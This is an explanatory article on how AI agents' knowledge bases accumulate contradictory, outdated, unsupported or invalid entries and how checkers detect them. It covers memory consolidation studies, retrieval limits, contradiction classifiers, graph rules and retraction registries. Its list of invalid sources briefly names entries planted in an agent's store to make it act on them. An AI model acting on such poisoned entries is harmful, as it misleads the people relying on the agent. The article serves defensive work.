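# Detecting unreliable or outdated evidence in the knowledge bases of AI agents

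## What an agent stores and how an entry goes wrong

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions over many steps using tools such as search engines, databases and booking forms. The model's parameters stay fixed while the agent works, so anything the agent needs to carry from one session to the next must be stored outside the model. The agent's knowledge base is the store it writes this information to and reads it from. Each item in the knowledge base, such as a note, a passage from a document or a single fact, is an entry.

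Agents treat entries as evidence, and a bad entry can keep causing bad actions long after the agent wrote it. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian press report, describes a case from research that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published on 6 November 2026. A Claude model was playing the video game Pokémon Red and had to cross a cave that runs from west to east. It used a building at the western entrance as a landmark, but its note placed the building on the eastern side. Whenever it left the building, it acted as if it had already crossed the cave. It fell off the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and did not reach the city beyond the cave. Nothing in the note's wording revealed the error, but the model found it when Anthropic's researchers had it compare its notes with the verbatim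 log of the session. After correcting the note, the model reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. This evidence comes from one demonstration in one game.

### Three kinds of store

Session memory holds what the agent recorded during earlier work, including notes, user preferences, results of tool calls and lessons from failed attempts. A document collection holds texts that people wrote, such as manuals, papers and price lists. The agent looks up passages in it when a request requires them, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A knowledge graph stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for example (drug X, tablet strength, 20 mg), so a program can follow links from one fact to the next. Many agents use more than one of these.

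*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) separates agent memory from RAG by what feeds the store. Classical RAG draws on external, mostly static knowledge for a single task, while agent memory keeps absorbing the results of the agent's own actions. The survey adds that the boundary has blurred, since both kinds of system now use the same indexes and graphs, and some document systems update themselves as they run. The difference still matters for checking entries because the errors have different sources. A document collection contains its authors' errors and goes out of date when nobody updates it. Session memory adds the agent's own mistakes, which have no outside author. Storing a sentence in a graph reduces it to three terms, so a condition such as "in adults" or "until March" is lost unless the graph has a place for it.

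### From writing to consolidation

An entry passes through four steps: writing, consolidation, retrieval and use. Hu and colleagues express the first three as operators on the memory state *M*. Formation, *F*, turns the raw material of a session, *φ*, into candidate entries. Evolution, *E*, merges the candidates into the store, resolves conflicts and discards what seems of little use, which gives a new state *M′* = *E*(*F*(*M*, *φ*)). Retrieval, *R*, uses the current observation *o* and the task *Q* to select a few entries from the store, *m* = *R*(*M′*, *o*, *Q*). The agent then chooses its action from *o*, *m* and *Q*, so entries that were not retrieved have no influence on the action, even if they contradict one that was.

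An agent has to choose what to record. Qubit reports that in the same Pokémon research, the older model Claude Sonnet 3.7 had filled 413 files with almost a million characters after about 10,000 steps, and had won one of the badges that mark progress in the game. Claude Fable 5 had written about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four badges. The game kept changing, so the older model's notes soon went out of date and it spent more and more time tidying them. Anthropic attributes Fable 5's advantage to recording only what the game did not already show. The two models differ in much besides their notes, so the comparison doesn't show how much the notes contributed.

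In consolidation, a model rewrites raw records into shorter entries. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey of memory compression, lists the risks as losing details, temporal order and conditions that a later task needs. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested repeated consolidation on 19 visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI type, all of which GPT-5.4 solved without memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it rewrite its memory after each puzzle. After ten rounds, accuracy on the same puzzles had dropped to 52.6%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of failures, but its text and figure give roughly that number as the remaining accuracy.) When the model consolidated all the puzzles in a single pass, accuracy stayed at 100%. The solutions were correct in both conditions, which suggests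 that the repeated rewriting caused the drop.

Accuracy can't rise on the nineteen puzzles because the model starts at 100%. However, it also fell on a wider set of 33 puzzles, where the mean over ten runs went from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds. An agent running GPT-5.5, a stronger model, with full control over its own memory rose from 78% to 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400. Agents that could keep their raw records did about twice as well as agents that had to consolidate every time.

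Some products now keep the original store when they consolidate memory. According to Claude Platform Docs' *Dreams*, memory stores accumulate duplicates, contradictions and stale entries over many sessions. To fix this, a "dream" reads the store together with past transcripts and writes a new store, which the developer can compare with the original and discard. OpenAI runs a similar background process for ChatGPT. The success rate on OpenAI's own measure of freshness rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, so about a quarter of cases still failed.

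### Why retrieval does not test validity

Most agents retrieve by similarity of meaning. An embedding model converts each entry into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings receive vectors that point in similar directions. The system converts the request in the same way, computes the cosine of the angle between the request *q* and each entry *e*,

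cos(*q*, *e*) = (*q* · *e*) / (|*q*| |*e*|),

and passes the entries with the highest values to the model. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), another survey, warns that similarity does not even guarantee relevance. Validity is further off still. The formula takes two texts and nothing else: no date, no source and no other entry that might disagree.

A statement that contradicts a stored entry can resemble it as closely as one that repeats it. "The service runs on port 8000" and "the service runs on port 8080" differ by one number, whereas a paraphrase of the first sentence may change most of its words. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, compared labelled pairs of statements and found a mean similarity of 0.812 for 22 contradictions and 0.800 for 32 duplicates. The sample is small and Yadav develops a commercial memory product, so the gap of 0.012 does not establish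 that contradictions are generally more similar than duplicates. But the two groups overlap heavily, so a similarity threshold would not reliably separate them.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested retrieval on real facts that had changed, such as athletes' teams and politicians' offices, with dates from the public database Wikidata. A question like "Which team does this player play for now?" names the player, and so does every stored version of the answer. Across 468 such facts, ranking by cosine similarity put an outdated version first 53.0% of the time. BM25, a standard method that ranks by shared words, did so 59.2% of the time, so the problem is not limited to embeddings. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) examined everything that reaches the model, not just the first result. With a store that did not process updates, 70.3% of prompts contained a superseded value,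 usually next to the current one. The test data were synthetic, and 80% of the facts had changed at least once, far more than in most real stores.

Leaving an obsolete entry in the knowledge base matters partly because models do not always pick the newer of two versions. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 74 questions, each with four numbered statements and the rule that a higher number replaces a lower one. Both models answered every question correctly when the statements were the newest fact and three unrelated ones. When the obsolete version of the fact replaced one unrelated statement, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and all 50 errors gave the obsolete value. Training may explain part of the effect, because the newest "facts" were made up (one names Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*),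 while the obsolete ones often matched what the models had already learned. Both models are also small, and the stronger one made far fewer errors.

### The fields that make checking possible

A check needs information that the text of an entry does not carry. Six fields cover most of it:

- **Content.** The claim itself, in words exact enough to compare with another claim.
- **Source.** Who or what produced the claim, with a pointer to the original. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of software agents, requires a link to at least one raw record, such as a file or the output of a command. An entry without sufficient provenance receives the mark "requires_review", and the system can bar it from retrieval.
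- **Time of the fact.** The period for which the claim holds.
- **Time of recording.** The moment at which the store received the claim.
- **Premises.** The other entries from which this one follows. In *MemLineage* (2026), each record lists the identifiers of its parent entries and a weight for each.
- **Status.** Whether the agent may rely on the entry at present. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, use four values: active, needs verification, historical only and superseded.

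The time a fact took effect can easily differ from the time it was recorded. A hospital may load a price list today that took effect two years ago, and a system that checks only the recording time will treat the list as new. For this reason, database researchers have distinguished "valid time" from "transaction time" since the 1980s.

A status field can also be wrong. Deng and Sinchaisri point out that the interval during which their store treats a fact as active may not match the period when the fact was true. If the software misses a revision, the old value stays active. The safeguard is to keep the underlying evidence records unchanged, as the memory system *Eywa* (2026) does. It revises only the beliefs derived from them, so a reviewer can always trace a belief back to the records behind it, much as the Claude model went back to its session log.

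The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) rates seven well-known memory systems from 2023 to 2025. All seven at least partly support tracing what the agent writes and retrieves, but none fully supports handling conflicts, detecting stale entries or verifying entries against evidence. The survey team assigned the ratings itself, without an independent second rater.

### An invented case: blood thinner X

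In this invented case, a hospital's agent must recommend whether to switch patients from their current blood thinner to a new one, X. Its knowledge base holds six relevant entries.

| Entry | Where it comes from | Content |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | A clinical trial | X causes fewer bleeds than the current drug |
| E2 | A review article that cites only E1 | X causes fewer bleeds than the current drug |
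| E3 | A price list, recorded 60 days ago | X costs less than the current drug |
| E4 | The agent's own note, without a source | X is safe for kidney patients |
| E5 | A message from the pharmacy | X tablets are 20 mg |
| E6 | A catalogue | X tablets are 40 mg |

From these the agent draws two conclusions. C1, that X causes fewer bleeds, rests on E1 or E2, and either is enough. C2, that X is cheaper, rests on E3. The recommendation D, to switch to X, needs C1, C2 and E4 together:

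C1 ← E1 or E2
C2 ← E3
D ← C1 and C2 and E4

D does not depend on E5 or E6, though both matter a great deal to whoever fills the prescription. Arrows of this kind form a dependency graph, which shows what else is in doubt once an entry fails.

### Four defects

| Defect | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Two or more entries cannot all be true of the same thing, at the same time and in the same sense | E5 and E6, if both describe the same tablet |
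| Invalid source | The source never existed, lacks standing for the claim, or is one that someone withdrew or planted | E1, if the journal retracts the trial |
| Unsupported claim | The available evidence does not license the full meaning of the entry | E4 |
| Outdated entry | The entry was true at the time of recording but no longer describes the present | E3, if the manufacturer has since raised the price |

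The retraction and the price rise are hypothetical. E3's age of 60 days is a reason to check it, but does not by itself make it outdated.

The defects are independent of one another and of whether the claim is true. If the journal retracts the trial because its investigators fabricated data, X may still cause fewer bleeds, but the hospital has lost its reason to believe so. If the price rose last month and nobody loaded the new list, E3 is outdated but contradicts nothing in the store, so comparing entries with one another won't reveal the problem. E4 could be true, current and consistent with every other entry, and still be unsupported. E5 and E6 may both come from sources that a pharmacist would normally trust. One entry can also have several defects at once.

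Each defect therefore needs its own kind of evidence. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues note that a reader can judge support and contradiction by comparing contents, but judging that an entry is no longer valid also requires authority and a sense of time. For example, notice of a retraction comes from the journal, and a new price comes from the supplier. They also distinguish influence from support, since a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything. E4 is such a case, because D cannot go ahead without it and no evidence supports it.

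### Flags, repairs and scores

A flag marks an entry as needing a check and leaves the entry unchanged. Resolving the problem means finding out what is true and changing the entry's content or status to match. Deletion removes the entry. A program can flag E5 and E6 just by detecting that they disagree, but somebody has to look at a box of tablets to resolve the disagreement.

Automatic repair can also do harm. When Deng and Sinchaisri deliberately made their store attach 5% of updates to the wrong fact, the current value was lost for 6.1% of queries. Deleting old entries is also a problem because they still have uses. In an example from the PACMI paper, a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco. The agent should stop using the Sydney address to recommend restaurants, but it still needs the address to answer where the user lived before.

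Researchers score a checker mainly by three numbers. Precision is the share of flagged entries that really are defective. Recall is the share of defective entries that the checker flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 10 of a store's 100 entries are defective and a checker flags 12 entries, 8 of them correctly, its precision is 8/12, or 0.67, its recall is 8/10, or 0.80, and its F1 is 0.73. Flagging every entry would raise recall to 1.00 but lower precision to 0.10 and F1 to 0.18. F1 gives equal weight to missed defects and false alarms, but a hospital may want to weight them differently.

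Precision also depends on how common defects are. The checker in this example raises 4 false alarms on 90 sound entries. In a store of 1,000 entries with the same 10 defects, the same checker would raise 44 false alarms beside the 8 correct flags, and precision would drop from 0.67 to 0.15. Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of defects than working stores do. PACMI's checker for outdated assumptions scored 1.00 on precision, recall and F1, but it was tested on 300 constructed queries, one in three of which contained such an assumption. Wang and colleagues call that benchmark diagnostic rather than naturalistic.

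## Contradictions between entries

### What counts as a contradiction

To decide whether entries cannot all be true of the same thing, at the same time and in the same sense, a checker must know what each entry is about, which date it refers to and what its words mean, but stored entries often leave those details out. In the hospital example, E5 puts X tablets at 20 mg and E6 puts them at 40 mg. Both entries could be true. The manufacturer may sell both strengths, so that the pharmacy's message and the catalogue describe different products. The 20 mg tablet may have replaced the 40 mg one after the catalogue went to print. Or one figure may count only the active substance while the other includes the salt that carries it. E5 and E6 contradict each other only if none of these explanations holds, and no one can tell that from the two entries alone. A useful flag therefore lists what to look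 up, in this case the product code and the date.

Rounding can make consistent entries appear to contradict each other. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, asked people to label conflicting facts and had to write rules for cases such as a population of 4.8 million in one article and 5 million in another. The two figures conflict if both are exact, but not if the second is a rounded version of the first.

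A contradiction can also involve three entries of which any two are compatible:

- An X tablet contains 20 mg.
- A box of X holds 10 tablets.
- A box of X contains 400 mg in total.

Ten tablets of 20 mg make 200 mg, so the three entries cannot all be true. Any two of them are consistent, so a checker that compares entries two at a time will never find the contradiction. Semnani and colleagues found a real case in Wikipedia. One article dates the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. Another passage says the sentence is on a seal impression from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dates that impression to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century. Neither passage refutes the article by itself, but together they do. Semnani and colleagues cover such cases by defining a claim *f* as inconsistent with a collection of passages *C* if some subset *E* of *C* refutes *f*.

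### What only resembles a contradiction

In an update, both entries were true, but at different times. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a 2010 guideline that recommends 400 international units of vitamin D and a 2020 guideline that recommends 600 to 800. The agent should follow the newer guideline and keep the older one as history. A later observation can also make an entry outdated without mentioning it, which is harder to detect and belongs under outdated evidence. In a difference of scope, the entries hold under different conditions, as when one says that X is safe for adults and the other that it is unsafe for children. Both can stay in the knowledge base as long as each states its condition. In a difference of opinion, two people judge the same matter differently, and the agent should report both views and who holds them.

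An entry can also contradict something the model learned in training, rather than another entry. What the model learned has no date or source, and no one can inspect it in the store. To find these contradictions, Wang and colleagues have the model answer a question twice, once from memory and once with the retrieved documents, and compare the answers. On 100 examples, this check was right 81% of the time. It found 77% of the contradictions, and 84% of those it reported were real.

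People don't always agree on these distinctions either. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) sorted sets of retrieved documents into five types: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information and misinformation. Reviewers agreed on the type in 94.8% of cases when screening candidates for the test set, and in 83.5% of the training examples, each of which was checked by two reviewers. A detector scored against labels like these can't be expected to match them much more often than the reviewers matched each other.

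The type of conflict matters because it determines how the system responds. When Wang and colleagues removed the step that identifies the type, their system still detected the same conflicts but treated them all as factual disputes. Accuracy on their 500-question test fell from 71.4% to 63.5%.

### From text to candidate pairs

Detection starts with a language model splitting each passage into atomic facts, short statements that can be checked separately, because one sentence often contains several claims. For example, a Wikipedia article on Oscar Niemeyer mentions that Lúcio Costa received a government commission in 1936, at the age of 29. One resulting atomic fact, "Lúcio Costa was 29 years old in 1936", conflicts with Costa's own article, which gives his date of birth as 27 February 1902. The splitting should keep dates, because Semnani and colleagues report that their system wrongly flagged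 facts from different periods when the atomic facts lacked a date.

Splitting also introduces errors. An automatic filter picked out 1,880 facts that seemed to conflict with something, but when annotators checked each one against the paragraph it came from, only 955 matched. A checker can therefore flag many claims that nobody made. The error rate among all extracted facts is likely lower, because a badly extracted fact is more likely to conflict with other text and so be picked out by the filter.

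The next step matches entities, so that the checker compares statements about the same thing. Matching by name alone can produce false contradictions. For example, one Wikipedia article gives 1805 as the birth year of the gunmaker Jonathan Browning, and another gives 1859 for his son of the same name. Semnani and colleagues found that all the systems they tested frequently confused entities that share a name.

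The checker then has to choose which pairs to compare, since comparing them all would take too much computation. A store with *n* entries contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 entries form 49,995,000 pairs. They also form about 167 billion sets of three, so an exhaustive search for conflicts like the one about the box of tablets is impractical. The usual solution is to compare each entry only with its nearest neighbours by embedding similarity. With 20 neighbours each, at most 200,000 pairs remain, and fewer if many entries are neighbours of each other. However, this method misses any conflict outside the neighbour lists. If 80% of the real conflicts are among the selected pairs and the next step catches 90% of those, the whole process catches 72%.

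Contradictory statements tend to be about the same subject, so similarity scores can be used to select candidate pairs. They can't be used to identify which pairs contradict each other, because contradictions and duplicates get overlapping scores, as Yadav found. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, took 5,000 facts from Wikidata and wrote a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated statement for each. In the vectors of a small embedding model, all three kinds overlapped in one cluster, and a larger model separated them only partly. A single linear projection trained on the same vectors separated paraphrases from contradictions. The vectors therefore contain information about agreement that cosine similarity doesn't capture but a trained classifier can use. The contradictions in this experiment were simple negations, which are probably easier to separate from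 paraphrases than conflicting numbers or dates are.

### Classifying pairs, and the problem of rare conflicts

The classifier labels each pair by whether one statement supports the other, refutes it, or does neither, a task called natural language inference. A small model can do this with little compute, and a common design sends only the pairs it classifies with low confidence to a larger model.

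Since precision falls as defects become rarer, even a good classifier will produce mostly false alarms among candidate pairs. Suppose that 0.5% of the 200,000 candidate pairs really conflict, which is 1,000 pairs, and that the classifier has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 2% of the compatible pairs:

True flags: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900
False flags: 0.02 × 199,000 = 3,980
Precision: 900 / (900 + 3,980) ≈ 18%

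The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45% for half the flags to be correct. Dismissing false flags also takes time. Semnani and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each fact, and at that pace 4,880 flags would take one person about 530 hours.

ConflictRAG is a recent example of the two-stage design. It works on the documents retrieved for one question, five at a time, which makes ten pairs. An embedding model converts the question together with each document into a vector. A small neural network then receives both vectors, the size of the difference between them in each position, and their product in each position. If its confidence is below 0.7, the pair goes to a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues trained the network on 2,400 pairs, with another 600 for validation, which they made by combining passages that support opposite answers to the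 same question. The test used 5,000 pairs:

| Method | Accuracy | Latency | Cost for 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model for every pair | 95.1% | 2,340 ms | $34.0 |
| Small network only | 89.2% | 120 ms | $0.0 |
| Both stages | 90.8% | 845 ms | $12.8 |

The two-stage version costs 62% less than using the language model for every pair, but it makes almost twice as many errors (9.2% against 4.9%). It improves on the small network alone by only 1.6 points, probably because the network is confident in many of its wrong answers, and those pairs are never passed to the language model.

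The language model costs $34 per 5,000 pairs, so checking every pair in a store of 10,000 entries would cost about $340,000. Checking only the 200,000 candidate pairs would cost $1,360, or $512 with both stages. Language model prices change quickly, but the cost ratio between checking all pairs and checking only candidates does not depend on them. The more accurate method may well be worth paying for when only candidates are checked.

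The test conditions were favourable because GPT-4o had inserted the conflicts into the test documents. People checked 100 of the samples and found that the insertion had worked in 91%. The detector's precision was 92.1% and its recall 85.6%. Together with the accuracy of 90.8%, these figures imply that about 42% of the test pairs conflicted and that the detector flagged about 5.4% of the compatible ones. If the same rates held for the 200,000 candidate pairs above, the detector would flag 856 pairs correctly and roughly 10,700 wrongly, a precision of about 7%. When Wang and colleagues applied the detector without retraining to AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose documents disagree naturally, F1 fell from 88.7% to 83.4%, and the share of pairs for which it named the right type of conflict fell from 74.3% to 65.7%.

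### Real contradictions in Wikipedia

CLAIRE, a system by Semnani and colleagues, looks for naturally occurring contradictions in Wikipedia. It starts from one atomic fact and searches the rest of Wikipedia for anything that refutes it. A language model runs the search in up to ten steps and decides after each one what to look up next. It can also request a note distinguishing entities with similar names, or an explanation of a technical term. CLAIRE then gives the fact an inconsistency score between 0 and 1. Because it gathers several passages before scoring the fact, it can find conflicts that show up only when two passages are read together.

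They first used CLAIRE to estimate how common contradictions are. It flagged 44 of 700 facts drawn at random from English Wikipedia, and people confirmed 23 of those, which gives a rate of 3.3% (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The true rate may be higher, since nobody checked the 656 facts that CLAIRE did not flag. About half of the flags were correct, a far larger share than in the calculation above, although the false-alarm rate was no lower, at about 3% (21 false flags on some 677 other facts). The share is larger because CLAIRE gives one verdict per fact, and 3.3% of facts conflict with something. A checker that gives one verdict per pair faces many more compatible cases for each real conflict.

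WikiCollide tests detection itself, using the 955 facts that remained after the check on extraction. People labelled 331 of them as inconsistent. Of these 331, 54.7% involved a conflict between numbers, and 23.0% differed by a single unit, often a year. On the test half of the data, CLAIRE reached an AUROC of 75.1%. This is the probability that a randomly chosen inconsistent fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one, so guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 69.3%, while calling every fact consistent would give 59.0%. Two simpler methods, which retrieve passages once and then judge them, reached AUROCs of 73.0% and 72.2%. The gap is small and all figures come from a single run, so CLAIRE's step-by-step search may have contributed little. The language model was the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and current models may well do better.

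Many of CLAIRE's false flags came from missing context. It treated translated titles of the same album as different, and it sometimes confused what a person believes with what is true. These errors involve the definition's distinctions of scope, sense and opinion, which seem to be harder for the system than finding two statements that differ.

The study with editors tested whether such a detector is still useful to people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each worked on two articles for 30 minutes. For one article, they had a browser extension that highlighted CLAIRE's flags and linked to the evidence, but they could not search elsewhere. For the other, they could use any other tool, including search engines and chatbots. With CLAIRE, they found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour on average, and seven of the eight felt more confident in identifying them. One editor was impressed at being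 able to see 126 flagged inconsistencies at a glance. Another was annoyed whenever the tool was wrong, and one pointed out that it had treated Georgian and Palladian architecture as mutually exclusive.

The result is encouraging, but the group was small and the articles were chosen because they contained several inconsistencies. In an ordinary article, editors would find fewer real conflicts among the flags. The tool did save them from searching for the other passage, which they named as one of the harder parts of working without it. When two passages are side by side, people already judge them fairly well.

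### Rules and scores in knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph makes some contradictions easier to find because it stores the subject and relation of each fact separately. A program can look up every value for one subject and one relation without comparing any texts. If the relation can have only one value, as with a date of birth, two different values contradict each other. A rule can also state that two classes have no members in common. If the graph lists the same entity as both a drug and a hospital, someone has probably merged two things with the same name.

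The standard language for such rules is SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language. A "shape" selects a class of things, sets the type and the minimum and maximum number of values for their relations, and specifies how serious a violation is. An example in *PolicyKG* (2026) requires every student to have at least one record of registering before classes begin. For the hospital, a shape could allow at most one tablet strength per drug product, which would catch E5 and E6 if both were attached to the same product. If the graph has a single node for X and the manufacturer sells two strengths, the rule raises a false alarm, so it only works if the graph distinguishes the products.

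*SHACL Validation in the Presence of Ontologies* (2025) explains that SHACL assumes the graph is complete, while OWL, another web standard for describing knowledge, does not. SHACL's assumption makes rules about missing values risky. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Niu, Li and Lin, 2025) reports that 75% of the people in the knowledge graph Freebase have no recorded nationality. A rule that requires a nationality would flag all of them, though the facts are merely absent. Rules that limit the number of values depend only on facts that are present, but SHACL and OWL can treat the same data differently. If a country may have only one capital and the graph lists both Bangkok and Phuket for Thailand, SHACL reports a violation. An OWL program concludes that Bangkok and Phuket are the same city, unless the graph states that they differ.

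When an update violates a rule, a system can reject it or store both the old and new values with a flag. In *KAPPS* (2026), a design for factory control systems, the database rejects any such update before storing it. This protects a factory from an impossible state, but in an agent's knowledge base it would favour whichever value arrived first. A correct new price could be rejected because an old one was already there. Storing both values avoids this. The flag is more useful if it includes the reasons for it, and the method in *Evidence-Carrying Validation for Knowledge Graphs* (2026) returns the facts and the condition behind every verdict, whether the check passed or failed.

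Rules miss any false fact that has the right form. *Contrastive Knowledge Graph Error Detection* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example (Bruce Lee, place of birth, China). Lee was born in San Francisco's Chinatown, but China is a place, and if the graph contains no other birthplace for him, none of the kinds of rules above would flag the error. Rules for one graph also seldom fit another, because experts have to write them for each subject area. An expert could catch the three-way conflict from the beginning of this section with a rule that multiplies tablets by strength and compares the result with the total in the box, but only if the expert had anticipated such a conflict.

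Learned scoring does without rules. CAGED, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, gives each triple (the subject, relation and object of one fact) a confidence score based on how well it fits the rest of the graph. It builds two networks of triples, one that links triples through their subjects and one that links them through their objects. From each network it computes a vector for the triple, *x* and *z*, using the triples around it. A sound triple should look similar from both directions, so *x* and *z* should be close, whereas for an erroneous one they tend to diverge, an idea that *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) takes up again. CAGED also learns vectors for the subject *h*, the relation *r* and the object *t*, such that *h* plus *r* lands near *t* for true facts. The distance that remains is the error *E*:

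*E* = |*h* + *r* − *t*|
confidence = σ(sim(*x*, *z*) − λ*E*)

Here sim is cosine similarity, λ is the weight of the second signal, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Reviewers would start with the lowest-confidence triples.

Zhang and colleagues tested CAGED on three public graphs in which 5% of the triples were erroneous. On NELL-995, a graph that a program built from web pages, 85.0% of the lowest-scoring 1% of triples were errors, but these made up only 17.0% of all errors. In the lowest-scoring 5%, precision and recall were both 51.6%, compared with 48.5% for the best of the older methods. Here too, precision depended on how common errors were. When 15% of the triples were erroneous, precision in the lowest-scoring 5% rose to 82.3%. Zhang and colleagues also labelled more than 5,000 triples from a medical graph by hand. CAGED gave most of the erroneous ones low scores,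 but they show this in a plot, without giving precision or recall.

A low score means that a triple is unusual, not that it contradicts another fact. If many drugs come in 40 mg tablets, (X, tablet strength, 40 mg) will get a high score even if it is false, while a true but rare strength will get a low one. The score also does not identify another fact for a reviewer to compare with the triple. Rules and scores complement each other because rules find explicit contradictions and can explain them, while scores can flag an unusual triple that contradicts no stored value.

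### Why a conflict does not show which entry is wrong

All these methods can establish that E5 and E6 disagree, but the disagreement is the same whichever of them is false. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, state this argument precisely for a clash between a retrieved document and the model. If exactly one of the two is right, the odds that it is the document depend on two terms:

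log odds = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio of the evidence)

The prior reflects how often documents are right in this setting, compared with the model. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the document is right than if the model is. When the only evidence is the size of the disagreement, and disagreements are equally large in both cases, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the odds do not change.

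AdaCAD is a method that gives a document more weight the more it changes the model's prediction. In a test on questions with a false document, the average weight was 0.375 when the model knew the right answer and 0.367 when it did not, a difference well within the margin of error. The weight did rise when the document was false, so it helped to detect the conflict, but it did not show whether to trust the document or the model's own knowledge. When Llama-3.1-8B knew the answer and the document was false, AdaCAD raised the rate of wrong answers to 69.7%, from 19.9% when the model simply read the document.

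The model's own knowledge can plausibly settle a contradiction between entries when the facts are familiar. In May 2024 a search engine repeated a forum joke that advised putting glue in pizza sauce, and a model that checked this against what it had learned would probably have rejected it. But a rule that always trusts one source, whether the model or the document, fails wherever that source is wrong. If a system that follows the document scores +70 when documents are right and −70 when they are wrong, which is within the range Pham Van and Tran measured for such methods, it scores 56 overall when 90% of documents are right and 0 when half are.

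One improved method for resolving contradictions between a document and a model's own knowledge has the model first write down what it knows, separately from its answer. The model does this six times, because what it knows tends to stay the same while its guesses vary. A small trained network estimates how reliable each statement is, and a second component weighs the document against the model, using a user-supplied figure for how often documents are right. When given a false document, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B correctly answered 67.0% of the questions it could answer unaided, up from 8.2%. Across the whole benchmark, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones was 45.3, against 29.4 for the best existing method. However, the system was developed on this benchmark and was given the true share of correct documents, which an agent's operator would have to estimate.

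The advantage disappeared when the model lacked the knowledge. On 1,000 yes/no questions about housing law, the model was wrong 60% of the time. The system scored 2.0, while just reading the document scored 11.4. Much of what an agent stores is even further from the model's training data than housing law. A model cannot have learned which port a company's server uses or which tablets one hospital's pharmacy has in stock. For entries like these, the agent has to resolve conflicts using evidence from outside the model, such as each source's standing, each entry's date or a new observation.

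## Invalid sources

An entry can also fail because of where it came from. A source can be invalid in four ways:

- **Withdrawn or corrected.** A journal retracts an article, or a publisher corrects a text. The copy in the agent's store looks the same as before.
- **Never existed.** A language model made up a reference, and nobody ever published the document it names.
- **No standing for the claim.** The source is genuine but has no authority on this matter. The catalogue behind E6 is a fair source for which tablets a supplier sells, but not for whether X is safe for kidney patients.
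- **Planted.** Somebody placed a false entry in the store so that the agent would act on it.

Withdrawn articles can be found by checking a registry of retractions, and invented ones by searching for the cited document. Whether a source is fit to support a claim depends on both the source and the claim, so a single score per source isn't enough. An expert in the field has to specify which sources can support which claims, for example that only a trial or a regulator's assessment can support a statement about safety. When someone has planted an entry in the knowledge base, the channel it came through is often the only sign.

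### Whether the claim has to go

Retracting the trial behind E1 would remove the evidence that X causes fewer bleeds, but it would not show the opposite. Suppose the odds that X is better were 1:1 before the trial, and that the trial's result is nine times as likely if X is better as if it is not. The trial then raised the odds to 9:1, and the retraction returns them to 1:1. They would fall to 1:9 only if someone produced equally strong evidence against X. An agent should therefore stop relying on the claim and look for other support, but it should not store the opposite claim.

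A status check is more useful if it returns the reason for a retraction along with the word "retracted", because some retracted articles may still report sound results. After a retraction for duplicate publication, the other copy of the article may still support the result, and a plagiarised article may report a sound finding that belongs to someone else, but fabricated data support nothing. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tallied the reasons given for about 12,650 retractions, many of which had several. Errors or unreliable results appeared in 27% of the notices, a paper mill or manipulated peer review in 22%, plagiarism in 11%, duplicate publication in 10%, and falsified or fabricated data in 7%.

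An official correction usually includes the correct text. For example, a correction to the French text of an EU directive on working time in road transport changed how long employers must keep records from "at least one year" to "at least two years". An entry with the old period is wrong about what the law requires, and the agent can replace it.

### Checking a source against a registry

A registry check uses a source's identifier to look up its record, compares the record with the details in the entry, and stores the source's status with the date of the check. For scholarly articles, the identifier is usually a DOI, a permanent code that publishers register with organisations such as Crossref. Crossref also distributes the Retraction Watch database of retractions, and the open index OpenAlex flags retracted works. Outside science, the EU publishes corrections to its laws in its Official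 Journal, and the RFC Editor publishes verified errors in Internet standards.

These registries are good but incomplete. Gracia randomly sampled 400 papers from the Retraction Watch database that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex contained 397 of them and flagged 392 as retracted, so a check against OpenAlex alone would have missed eight. Coverage of recent retractions may be worse, because records take time to spread. A product can also fail to use a retraction status that is freely available. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes an article that carried a red retraction banner on its publisher's site and a warning in PubMed, the main index of medical literature. The research assistant SciSpace returned the article without flagging the retraction.

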